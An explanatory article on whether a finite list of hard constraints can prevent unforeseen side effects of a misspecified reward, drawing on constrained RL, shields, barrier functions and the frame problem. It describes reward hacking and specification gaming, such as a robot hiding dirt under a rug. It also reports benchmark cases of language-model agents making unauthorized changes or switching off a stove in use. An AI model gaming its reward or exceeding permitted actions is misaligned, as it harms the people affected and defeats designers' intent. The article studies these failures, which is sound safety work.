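# Can a finite list of hard constraints cover the unforeseen side effects of a misspecified reward?

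## What are misspecified rewards, side effects and hard constraints?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that designers assign to what happens, such as one point for each parcel that arrives or minus one for each second of delay. Designers can seldom put everything they care about into that number, so many add a list of hard constraints, which are rules the agent must follow however much reward it would gain by breaking them. For example, a robot may have to stay out of certain rooms or keep its speed under a limit whenever a person is nearby. Whether such a list can also prevent harms that the designers did not foresee depends on what goes wrong when a reward is incomplete.

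The standard model of such an agent is the Markov decision process. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as the robot's position and which doors are open. In each state the agent picks an action, and a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. The reward function scores each step. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state, and the optimal policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. Changes in the world that never affect this total don't change which policy is optimal.

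### Misspecified rewards

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the problem using two reward functions. The first, $r^*$, represents the designer's preferences, and the second, $\hat{r}$, is the proxy that the designer writes down and the agent maximizes. The proxy is misspecified when the behaviour that maximizes it differs from what the designer wants.

Bad behaviour alone does not prove that a reward is misspecified, because the agent may have trained too little. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching exercise, separates the two cases in a small grid with pits, where falling into a pit becomes the better choice once the reward for it passes 7.774. At a reward of +20, the optimal policy, calculated exactly, heads for the nearest pit, and the learning agent found that policy in all ten runs. At +5, the agent also went for the pits, although the optimal policy did not.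 More training would help at +5, but at +20 it would only make the agent better at reaching the pit.

Designers usually repair a reward by trial and error. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how they write a proxy reward, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does and edit the reward to remove the unwanted incentive. This process addresses the problems that designers notice while watching the agent.

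### Side effects

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) contains the statement of the side-effect problem that later work keeps returning to. It describes a robot whose task is to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over whenever that is quicker. The designers can subtract reward for a broken vase if they think of it. But the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone can "identify and penalize every possible disruption". A reward that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly puts no value on the rest, so even a tiny gain on the task can outweigh a major disruption elsewhere.

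A side effect is a change to the world that the task did not require. It differs from reward hacking, in which the agent earns reward without doing the job in the spirit the designer intended. For example, a cleaning robot hacks its reward if it switches off its camera to avoid seeing any mess. The robot with the box is not reward hacking, because it does move the box as intended.

Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be harmful on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves and a disruption undoes some of that. They also thought that side effects are similar across tasks. For example, knocking over furniture is bad whether a robot is painting or cleaning. They gave no data for either argument, but these arguments are why researchers looked for general remedies instead of leaving each designer to patch each reward.

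Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, attribute side effects to the agent's model of its surroundings, which is always incomplete. If a self-driving car's model includes travel time but nothing about splashing pedestrians, driving fast through a puddle is optimal. They give three reasons why the agent lacks such knowledge: designers find side effects hard to identify beforehand, the agent is used in a different environment from the one it was tested in, and users differ in which side effects they mind.

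On this account, a side effect can occur even when the objective is sound. In Boston, self-driving cars programmed not to hit obstacles stopped in front of seagulls that would not move. The cars lacked the information that edging forward startles the birds into leaving, and developers later added it. A ban on hitting obstacles is the kind of rule engineers put on a list of hard constraints, so the list itself can cause side effects.

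Two years later, the same three researchers formally defined the idea in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022). In their definition, a trajectory $\zeta$ is a sequence of states and actions, $E$ is an environment, and $N(\zeta, E)$ is the probability that a side effect occurs when the agent follows $\zeta$ in $E$. Their example is a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it, because the designers overlooked the rug. The same push across a bare floor would not do this damage, so the formula has to include $E$. The size of the penalty also depends on how much dirt the owner will tolerate. They assume, without trying to prove it, that it is "practically impossible" to identify every side effect at design time.

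### A delivery robot in a hospital

Delivery robots already work in hospitals. Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles uses three and Rochester Regional Health in New York uses eight, according to CBS News. Both use Moxi, made by Diligent Robotics, which opens doors with a robotic arm, according to Northwestern Medicine's *Digital Robotics Help Clinicians Put Patients First*. The company puts the number of hospitals at over 25 in The Robot Report's *Five years of operation shape Diligent Robotics rollout of Moxi 2.0* (2026).

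A hypothetical robot of this kind earns one point per delivery, and its rounds take it in and out of an isolation room. It makes 12 deliveries an hour if it props the door open and 10 if it closes the door each time. Its hard constraints cover collisions, speed near people and locked areas. Propping the door open breaks none of them, because the robot hits nobody, drives slowly and has permission to enter. Over an eight-hour shift, the robot earns 16 extra points by leaving the door open, so that is the highest-scoring policy the constraints allow.

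Nobody listed air pressure. The ventilation in an isolation room for airborne infections extracts more air than it supplies, which keeps the pressure slightly below the corridor's and makes air flow inwards. Curry TB Center's *Airborne Infection Isolation Rooms* (2023) puts the minimum difference at 2.5 pascals, about one forty-thousandth of atmospheric pressure, though hospitals often set 12.5 to allow for disturbances from lifts and doors. The difference vanishes as soon as the door opens. An anteroom can preserve the containment, but suppose this room has none.

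The air that drifts out may carry droplet nuclei, the dried remains of coughed droplets, which can spread tuberculosis and measles. The nuclei can stay in the air indefinitely and travel long distances, according to the *Guidelines for Environmental Infection Control in Health-Care Facilities* (2003) from the CDC, the US public-health agency.

Closing the door after every visit reduces the leak but doesn't end it. In *Different Types of Door-Opening Motions as Contributing Factors to Containment Failures*, Tang, Nicolle and colleagues (2013) built one-tenth-scale isolation rooms in water tanks and filmed dye as the doors opened and a model figure passed through. Hinged doors moved far more dye than sliding ones. The tanks had no ventilation or pressure difference, so the results can't be used to estimate how much a working room leaks. They do suggest that the slower policy has a side effect,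 a brief exchange of air at each visit. Keeping the door open, though, would leave the room without containment for hours.

The designers could have fixed the problem easily if they had thought of the door. A penalty of more than two points for each hour the robot props the door open would make closing it the better policy, and a flat ban on propping it open would also work. Both fixes use existing techniques and only require the designers to know that the door matters.

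### Three ways for a harm to slip past the list

The isolation room can go wrong in three different ways, and each has a different remedy.

In this example, the people who wrote the list didn't think of the harm, but others in the building knew about it. Hospitals fit these doors with self-closing devices and post signs telling people to keep them shut, as the Curry TB Center recommends. The list's writers would have found the missing entry if they had spent an afternoon with the infection-control staff. Some harms, however, are unknown to everyone until they happen. A robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. Saisubramanian and colleagues note in their 2020 survey that this problem emerged only after the product reached Asia.

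Alternatively, the engineers may know about the air pressure and leave it out. Perhaps the robot carries no gauge, or the rule would mean two fewer deliveries an hour and somebody judged the risk small. Existing techniques can fix this kind of omission once someone decides to use them. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) studies a simulated cleaning task with a deliberate gap between the written reward and the true one, in order to measure exactly how a constraint affects that gap. Such a test shows how well a constraint closes a gap that the experimenters built, but it provides no evidence about gaps they are unaware of.

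A constraint may also cover a harm and still fail to prevent it because the measurement is poor. Suppose the engineers do cap the loss of pressure. The Curry TB Center warns that some gauges are not accurate at differences as small as 2.5 pascals. The CDC guidelines call for monitoring the airflow with the door closed, so an inspector who shuts the door to take a reading could pass a room whose door had been open all morning. Household robots raise a similar problem. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) cautions against presenting force, temperature or spillage as direct evidence about human injury. How far a constraint on force protects people is a separate empirical question.

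Better instruments help when a harm is badly measured, and engineers can decide to account for a harm they left out. But they can't add a specific constraint for a harm nobody thought of, which makes this the hardest case for a finite list.

### What makes a physical environment open

A chessboard is a closed environment because the rules fix every piece and move in advance. A hospital robot works in an open environment, where its designers cannot list beforehand everything it will meet or affect.

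Side effects are hard to foresee partly because robots encounter unknown objects. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida, whose task was to cover the floor, ran over animal faeces and smeared them around the house as it continued its cycle. Other people also make effects harder to predict because they move about, act on their own initiative and disagree about what counts as damage. Effects may also come late. Someone who breathes in tuberculosis bacteria from the corridor would fall ill, if at all, long after the robot had received its point for the delivery. Robots also sense only part of their surroundings. One with cameras can see that a door is open but still have no reading of the air pressure. A robot may even detect an effect without recognising it as harmful. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a robot that can observe the scratch it has made on a wall but has no information that scratches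 are undesirable.

Most of the 32 simulated household tasks in *OopsieVerse* (2026) have an easy strategy that reaches the goal but risks damage, and a safer one that takes more care. The hospital robot faces a similar choice. *HomeLoop* (2026), also in simulation, tested the language model Gemma 4 31B as the controller of a household robot, first in one main house and then in ten others. The model made no prohibited interventions in the main house. In the other homes it made them in 15 episodes, and in seven of the eight homes with a cooking task it switched off the stove while a resident was using it. Its success rate over 174 pairs of home and task was 42.0%, compared with the 60.3% predicted from its results in the main house. The test used one model and one random seed, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But the benchmark could count the prohibited interventions only because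 its designers had already listed them, and an unlisted harm in the same ten homes would not have affected the score.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the model made a change the user had not authorized. The share was 12.8% among runs that met the user's goal, but this includes ambiguous requests, where the right response was to ask first and the benchmark counts the goal as met by default. Without those requests, the share was 4.1%. Unauthorized changes can be counted in these tests because a log records every change and each task comes with an explicit set of permitted ones, whereas no log records every change to the air, floors and people of a hospital ward.

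### Constraints, penalties and defaults

Engineers have three broad kinds of safeguard against side effects.

An enumerated constraint is a rule written in advance that forbids a named state or action or caps a named cost. Engineers build it into the optimization as a limit the policy must respect, or enforce it with a shield, which overrides any action that would make a violation unavoidable.

An impact regularizer is a penalty on how much an agent changes the world, or what can still be achieved in it, relative to a baseline such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) summarizes two well-known forms. Relative reachability penalizes the agent for losing access to states it could otherwise have reached, and attainable utility preservation penalizes it for large changes in how well it could pursue other goals.

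When a system with a conservative default is unsure, it stops, asks a person, or stays close to behaviour that people already know is acceptable. In one version that Saisubramanian and colleagues describe in the survey, the agent first looks for a plan that leaves unchanged every feature of the environment it isn't sure it may alter. If no such plan exists, it asks a human which of those features it may alter.

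## What does a hard constraint guarantee, and when is that enough?

How firmly a hard constraint holds depends on the method that enforces it. Some methods only keep a cost's average below a limit, while others block individual actions. All rely on assumptions about the list of constraints, the robot and its surroundings.

### Budgets on an average

Much of the research on constraints in reinforcement learning uses the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define it by adding cost signals $C_1, \dots, C_m$ to an ordinary Markov decision process. A cost signal is a number, separate from the reward, that counts one kind of listed harm, such as 1 for each collision. Each signal has a limit $d_i$, and the agent must solve

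$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t C_{i,t}\Big] \le d_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $R_t$ and $C_{i,t}$ are the reward and the costs at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma < 1$ makes later steps count for less. If engineers know every transition probability and there are few states, they can solve the problem exactly by linear programming. Robots have too many states for that, so their controllers learn approximate solutions.

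The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means that each limit applies to an average over all the ways a run could go. Many constraints that engineers call hard are budgets of this kind. For example, *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses a limit of 25 in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Suppose that each step inside a hazard costs 1, without discounting. A policy that spends 25 steps in the hazard every episode meets the limit, and so does one that spends 100 steps there in one episode out of four and none in the other three, because both average 25.

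*TRC* (2023) calls this type of problem "expectation-constrained" and instead uses the conditional value at risk, which is the average over only the worst share of outcomes. A limit on that average would distinguish the two policies.

Even a guarantee of zero violations can refer to an average. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) prove that, with high probability, every policy their algorithm runs during learning has zero constraint violation. But they count a policy as safe when its expected cost is at or below the threshold. If a hospital set the threshold at 0.01 collisions per shift, a robot that hit somebody once in a hundred shifts on average would have zero violation. Their constraints on single steps also limit the expected cost at each step.

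A budget of zero is stricter. The number of collisions can't be negative, so its average is zero only if the robot has no chance of colliding. But a learning agent estimates this average from a limited number of runs, and a thousand shifts without a collision don't rule out a risk of one in several thousand.

### Learning to stay within the budget

A common way to solve a CMDP is to put a price on each cost. The price, written $\lambda$, is called a Lagrange multiplier. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, describe how an ordinary learning algorithm can then train on the reward $R - \lambda C$ while a second rule adjusts the price after each episode:

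$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(C_{\text{episode}} - b)\big).$$

The budget is $b$, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the price moves. The price rises when the agent overspends and falls when it underspends.

In the isolation-room example, suppose the engineers do think of the door, assign a cost of 1 to each hour the robot props it open, and set a budget of one hour per eight-hour shift. As with a fixed penalty, closing the door becomes the better choice once the price passes 2. Let the price start at 0 with $\alpha = 0.15$, and assume that at the start of each shift the robot adopts the best policy for the current price.

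The robot props the door open for all of the first two shifts, which raises the penalty to 1.05 and then to 2.10. It closes the door in the third shift, and the penalty drops to 1.95. That is below 2, so the robot props the door open for all of the fourth shift and the penalty rises to 3.00. Seven shifts with the door closed bring it back to 1.95, and the cycle repeats. From then on, the room has no containment for one entire shift in every eight. The door is open for an average of exactly one hour per shift, as the budget requires.

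A real learner changes its policy more gradually, and Girstl and colleagues note that the method converges to the optimal policy given unlimited data. That policy still only has to meet the budget on average. Achiam and colleagues point out that until the method converges, nothing guarantees that the policies it tries will meet the budget even on average.

Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimization, or CPO, to keep costs near the limit throughout training. At each update, CPO uses recent experience to estimate how a slightly different policy would change the reward and the costs. It then picks the change that most improves the reward, provided that the predicted cost stays within budget and the new policy stays close to the old one. The prediction can be wrong, so they also prove a bound on how far the true expected cost of the new policy can exceed the limit:

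$$J_{C_i}(\pi_{k+1}) \le d_i + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

In this formula, $J_{C_i}(\pi_{k+1})$ is the expected total cost of the new policy, and $\delta$ is the largest step CPO may take. $\epsilon$ is the most that choosing one action with the new policy can change the expected future cost in any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the theorem allows the cost to exceed its limit by up to about 1,400 times $\epsilon$, so it guarantees little about any single update unless $\epsilon$ is tiny.

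CPO did much better than this worst case in the paper's experiments, where simulated robots earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone, or collected apples while avoiding bombs. It held the cost close to the limit in every task. The adjustable penalty was less reliable. In the circle task, a four-legged robot kept roughly to the limit until it learned to run, and then its costs rose faster than the penalty weight did. On the same task, a fixed weight of 1 was too low to prevent massive costs, while at 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

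A later paper, *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024), reports that CPO tends in practice to oscillate around the limit and overshoot it by a wide margin. This happens partly because the cost estimates are noisy, and partly because the constraint doesn't affect the update until the policy is close to the limit.

Gao and colleagues found that the cost estimates are also biased downwards. They compared the estimates of CPO and of a Lagrangian method with true costs averaged over 1,000 episodes, and both methods consistently underestimated. When a policy is over budget, training favours the actions with the lowest estimated cost, often those whose cost the agent has underestimated, so costly states look safer than they are. For example, suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. The lower estimate is 8 three times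 out of four and 12 otherwise, which averages 9.

A method called MICE corrects errors in predicting a listed cost. It stores the unsafe states that the agent has visited and adds an extra cost whenever the agent comes near a similar one. Across eight simulated tasks, it greatly reduced violations during training while earning about as much reward as the other methods or more. It can't do the same for a harm that has no cost signal, because there is no estimate to correct.

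### Shields

A large enough reward can outweigh a penalty. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, argue that blocking an action can therefore work better than penalizing it heavily. The main drawback they see is that people have to understand which actions can lead to unacceptable outcomes.

A shield blocks actions in this way. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) show how to build one for a 100-litre hot-water tank. An agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

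The engineers start by writing these rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. The rule for closing the valve is

$$G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close})\big),$$

where $G$ means "at every step" and each $X$ moves one second ahead. If the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must also be closed in the two seconds after that. Software translates the rules into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the water level and valve setting each second and remembers what matters for the rules, such as how long ago the valve closed. Any breach sends the automaton into an error state.

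The engineers also need a model of the tank. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second when the valve is open, and flows out at 0 to 1 litres a second whether or not the valve is open. The level therefore changes by between 0 and +2 litres each second when the valve is open, and by between −1 and 0 when it is closed. The model doesn't need probabilities, but it must include everything the real tank could do.

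An algorithm then combines the automaton and the model into a game with 602 states. In each round, the environment picks a water level that the model allows and the controller picks a valve setting. The algorithm computes the winning region, which is the set of states from which the controller can avoid an error forever, whatever the environment does. It can do this by starting with every state that isn't an error and repeatedly removing those from which the environment can force the controller out of the remaining set.

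The shield permits an action only if it is certain to keep the game inside the winning region. In the tank, it blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at 2 litres a second could bring a tank at 94 litres to 100. It also blocks closing the valve below 4 litres, since three seconds of outflow could then empty the tank. The shield therefore acts well before anything has gone wrong.

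Engineers can place the shield before the agent, where it provides a list of safe actions, or after the agent, where it replaces unsafe choices with safe ones. In the second case, they have to keep the shield running after training, because the agent may have learned a policy that still picks unsafe actions and relies on the shield to correct them.

A shield's guarantee covers every run, while a budget on an average limits only the mean across runs. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the guarantee as ensuring that the agent and shield together never violate the written specification.

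### Control barrier functions

The tank's shield works with a finite set of states. For a moving robot, whose position and speed vary continuously, engineers often use a control barrier function. This is a function $h(x)$ of the robot's state $x$ that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. If the robot moves according to $\dot{x} = f(x) + B(x)u$, where $u$ is the control input, then some available input must always satisfy

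$$\nabla h(x)^{\top}\big(f(x) + B(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha\,h(x).$$

The left side is the rate at which the safety margin $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it approaches zero. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) defines safety as forward invariance, meaning that a system that starts inside the safe set never leaves it, and a control barrier function makes this possible. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) describes the usual filter, which replaces the task controller's proposed input with the closest input that meets the condition.

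For example, a delivery robot driving towards a stationary person must stay at least half a metre away, so $h = x - 0.5$, where $x$ is the distance between them in metres. Driving forward at speed $u$ shrinks the margin at rate $u$, so the condition becomes $u \le \alpha(x - 0.5)$. With $\alpha = 1$ per second, a robot set to travel at 1 metre a second can do so until it is 1.5 metres from the person. At 1 metre it must slow to half a metre a second, and at half a metre it must stop. A smaller $\alpha$ makes it slow down sooner. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a similar adjustable parameter for systems that move in discrete steps, ranging from a permissive check that the next state is safe to a filter that intervenes early.

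### What the guarantees assume

Shields and barrier functions need a sound model. If water entered the tank at 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 9 litres and flood it, even though the shield had worked as designed. Alshiekh and colleagues make this assumption explicit in the game, which the controller wins whenever the environment does something the model excludes.

The barrier example has the same weakness, because a person can walk towards a robot that has already stopped. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays within a relaxed version of the safe set. If engineers know the maximum size of the disturbances, they could leave extra room for them.

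The sensors also have to be accurate. A robot whose distance sensor reads 0.3 metres too far would stop 0.2 metres from the person, while its filter calculated that the rule had held. In a CMDP, the learning algorithm can only count the costs it receives. Gao and colleagues got exact costs from their simulator, but they caution that costs in real applications may be noisy.

A safe action must also exist. In the distance example, the robot could change its speed at once, but a heavy robot with weak brakes may already be too close and moving too fast to stop. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, study cases where no input satisfies both the safety rule and the limits of the motors. For some linear systems, they derive tests that engineers can run beforehand.

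The learning algorithms of Li and colleagues have a similar requirement. To avoid violations from the start, the agent must already know a policy that stays strictly below every limit. Li and colleagues suggest that a cautious rule-based controller could serve as this policy for self-driving cars. A hospital robot could often just stop, but if it stops in the doorway of an isolation room, it keeps the door open.

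Finally, the list has to be complete. Before a shield decides anything, it reduces the full state of the world to a few labels, such as the three ranges of water level in the tank example. A shield against collisions might use labels for speed and distance to the nearest person. It would then treat two wards that differ only in air pressure as the same. Leaving out irrelevant details keeps the game small enough to solve, but somebody has to decide which details are irrelevant.

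If engineers later find that the list is missing a constraint, they can build a new shield and place it after the same agent. Adding a cost function to a CMDP usually means retraining the policy from scratch, though Girstl and colleagues developed a method that adapted to changed cost functions within a few interactions in a small navigation task.

### The hospital door under a collision budget

In the original hospital example, the list covers collisions, speed and locked areas but not the door. Suppose that the robot averages 0.02 collisions per shift whether it props the door open or closes it each time. It makes 96 deliveries per shift with the door open and 80 with the door closed. Under a price $\lambda$ on collisions, the difference between the two policies is

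$$(96 - 0.02\lambda) - (80 - 0.02\lambda) = 16.$$

The collision penalty cancels out, so propping the door open scores 16 points higher whether $\lambda$ is 1 or 1 million. Tightening the collision limit doesn't help either, because a limit of 0.05 collisions allows both policies and a limit of 0.01 forbids both. Under the lower limit the robot would have to drive more carefully, and if propping the door still saved time without adding collisions, doing so would again score higher. The same holds for any number of constraints. If two policies are equal on every constrained quantity, their ranking depends only on the reward.

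In practice, the collision rates would probably differ a little. A robot that makes more deliveries travels further, so it could have more collisions. A strict enough collision budget might then favour closing the door. But if the robot's arm sometimes bumped people as it pulled the door shut, the same budget would favour leaving it open. In either case, the effect on the air would depend on which choice happened to cause fewer collisions.

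Shields and barrier filters built from the same list don't change the outcome either, because propping the door open breaks no rule on the list. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) warn that agents trained with methods for avoiding irrecoverable mistakes can still converge to arbitrarily undesirable policies if the objective is wrong. The hospital robot is a mild case because it still delivers its parcels.

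### A complete list in a small world

A list can cover every way for the reward to go wrong if the world is small enough. The cleaning robot in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* lives on a grid of 25 cells, with four units of dirt and a bin. It has 40 steps to move, vacuum up dirt, drop it in the bin or cover it with a rug, and it can carry one unit at a time. The true reward counts the units that reach the bin. The robot trains on a proxy from a cheap sensor, which counts the cells that don't look dirty, so a rug over dirt counts the same as a clean floor.

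Tests of two hand-written policies confirmed that the proxy hardly separates honest work from cheating. Over 20 random layouts, a policy that covered all the dirt scored 24.0 on the sensor and delivered nothing, while an honest policy scored 23.9 and delivered 3.6 units on average.

The cost signal charges 1 each time the robot covers dirt, and 1 if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Each unit of dirt can then meet only four fates:

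| What happens to the dirt | Gain in proxy reward | True reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot delivers it to the bin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The robot covers it with a rug | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot picks it up but never delivers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot leaves it on the floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the gain in proxy reward equals the true reward plus the cost, so the totals for a whole episode must match as well:

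$$\text{proxy} = \text{true} + \text{cost}.$$

The cost therefore measures exactly how far the proxy overstates the robot's work. If engineers cap the cost at $K$, the true reward is at least the proxy gain minus $K$. This bound holds in every episode, a much stronger guarantee than a limit on the average cost would give. But it doesn't ensure that the robot cleans anything, because a robot that stands still has a cost of zero.

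An agent trained on the proxy alone covered two units of dirt and delivered none, for a true reward of 0. The constrained agent covered none and delivered two, for a true reward of 2 out of a possible 4. It trained with a fixed penalty of 2 for each unit covered, which outweighs the gain of 1 from covering it. No agent trained under the hard cap itself, so only the algebra supports the guarantee for the cap.

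The constraint may not account for all of the improvement. The constrained agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of every training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, newer data overwrote these demonstrations, and the agent's true performance fell back towards that of the unconstrained one. A fair test of the cost signal would give both agents the same demonstrations and training time.

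Some of the reported figures are also inconsistent. The paper describes the final constrained policy as free of abandoned dirt, but its measured cost was 1. Since the policy did no covering, that cost can only mean it ended the episode still carrying a unit of dirt. The paper also reports gains of 2 and 3 for the two agents, but both finished with a sensor score of 23 on what appears to be the same layout, so their gains should be equal.

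The experiment used a single fixed layout, and the paper doesn't claim that the trained behaviour carries over to others. The identity holds in any layout, but only if the list of fates is complete. The cost signal targets two exploits that were already known, and these and honest delivery are the only ways the robot can raise its score.

The identity would fail if the robot could also sweep dirt off the edge of the grid. The sensor would register a clean cell, so the proxy would rise by 1 while the true reward and the cost both stayed at 0. A robot that swept away all four units would get the maximum proxy reward and satisfy even a cost cap of zero without delivering anything. This can't happen in the gridworld because none of the robot's six programmed actions moves dirt off the grid.

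## Can any finite list cover the side effects of an open physical environment?

A finite list can forbid infinitely many things. For example, a limit on a robot's speed near people rules out every higher speed, anywhere in the building and near anyone the robot might meet. Whether a list is sufficient therefore depends on whether its concepts, such as speed and distance, cover the harms the robot could cause, rather than on the list's length.

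*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that controls the switches at a railway junction. Two switches have four possible settings, one of which makes two trains collide. If the reward is correct for the other three settings but highest for the collision, maximizing it causes the collision. Engineers could forbid that setting by name, but 20 switches have 1,048,576 settings, too many for anyone to check one by one. A single rule that two trains may never occupy the same stretch of track covers every collision, including those in settings nobody has checked.

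The list could consist of the single rule "cause no harm." That list is finite and complete, but a robot could follow it only with a program that recognizes every harm, and the designers don't have one. A usable rule has to refer to things the robot can measure or predict.

Any list of constraints treats two states alike if they differ only in something the rules don't refer to. If one state is harmful and the other harmless, the rules must either permit both or forbid both. For example, a shield that ignores air pressure can't forbid a state with dangerous pressure while permitting an otherwise identical state with safe pressure.

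Forbidding both is sometimes acceptable. If the hospital banned the delivery robot from isolation rooms because it got in the nurses' way, the ban would also stop the robot from propping the door open, even if nobody had thought about air pressure. But the robot could no longer deliver anything to those rooms. A broad rule can prevent harms that nobody considered when writing it, but it can also prevent useful work.

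### Effects of effects

To find out which harms a list misses, designers have to work out what the robot's actions change. McCarthy and Hayes described a version of this difficulty, the frame problem, in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules: painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving an object gives it a new position. Suppose someone paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden. A program that reasons only from these rules can't conclude that the object is still blue, because neither excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour.

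Programmers can add a statement, called a frame axiom, for each property an action leaves unchanged. With $M$ actions and $N$ properties, they need almost $M \times N$ frame axioms. A hospital robot with 50 actions and 1,000 relevant properties would need nearly 50,000, most of them obvious, such as that calling a lift does not unlock the pharmacy.

Researchers avoid this work by assuming that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary, a default called the common-sense law of inertia. Classical logic can't express this default because new facts never cancel an earlier conclusion, so researchers developed logics that allow exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this technical side of the frame problem as more or less solved.

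The default works well for planning but badly for finding side effects. It saves engineers from writing 50,000 statements, but it also makes the robot treat every overlooked effect as nonexistent. For example, if the robot's model has no link between the door and the air pressure, the robot predicts that opening the door will leave the pressure unchanged.

Many of these overlooked effects are indirect, and researchers call working them out the ramification problem. For example, if a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard and there is a spoon in the cup, the spoon moves too. A common shortcut is to update only the facts that the task directly concerns, so the robot would record the cup's new location but still list the spoon as being in the cupboard.

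The chain of effects is longer in the isolation room, where the open door causes a loss of pressure, which leads to an infection in the corridor. Each link is familiar to some specialist, but a robotics engineer may know none of them.

Engineers could write a constraint for any link in this chain. A ban on propping the door open needs no pressure gauge, but it does nothing if the robot parks against the grille that extracts the room's air. A limit on pressure loss covers the door, the grille and any other cause, even one nobody has thought of. But somebody still has to know that pressure matters. To prevent the loss and not just detect it, the robot must also be able to predict which of its actions affect the pressure.

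Philosophers have taken the frame problem more broadly, asking how a robot could ever establish that it had considered all the consequences of an action. Jerry Fodor argued that anything could turn out to be relevant. Considering only relevant properties doesn't help much, because relevance depends on context. If a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard to make tea, it matters that the cup is now ready to fill, but if it does so to clean the cupboard, it matters that the shelf where the cup stood is now exposed.

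One reply is that people also miss consequences and manage well enough. Fodor answered that this doesn't explain where to draw the boundary. A hospital might reasonably accept a list that reflects a careful person's foresight, but the list would still omit side effects that careful people don't foresee.

The frame problem arose for programs that store their knowledge as explicit sentences, and its logical version doesn't affect robots built in other ways. A neural network could learn that a spoon in a cup moves with the cup without anyone stating it. But a list of constraints is a set of explicit sentences whatever kind of program controls the robot, so whoever writes the list still has to decide which effects to mention.

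### Harms that depend on the whole run

Some side effects are non-Markovian, meaning that they depend on a sequence of states and actions rather than on any single one. *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) returns to the self-driving car that splashes through puddles. Its user may tolerate this occasionally but not often. The harm depends on how many times the car has already done it, and the car's state may not include that count because navigation doesn't require it.

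In one version of the example, driving fast through more than a quarter of the puddles on a trip counts as a mild side effect, even with no pedestrians nearby. Srivastava and colleagues consider it infeasible to list all such trips. On a route with 20 puddles, there are 1,026,876 ways to take more than a quarter of them fast. But counting the puddles taken fast, up to six, is enough to identify every one of these trips, so the obstacle isn't the number of harmful trips.

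The counter is a simple case of a finite state controller, a small machine that moves between a few states as observations arrive. Srivastava and colleagues attach one to a constrained Markov decision process so that the planner can limit side effects that build up over a trip. However, the controller receives only certain high-level observations, such as whether the car is in a puddle, whether pedestrians are nearby and whether the speed is high. Srivastava and colleagues assume that these observations come with the problem. The controller can track any pattern in them that fits in its memory, but it can't respond to a harm that depends on anything else.

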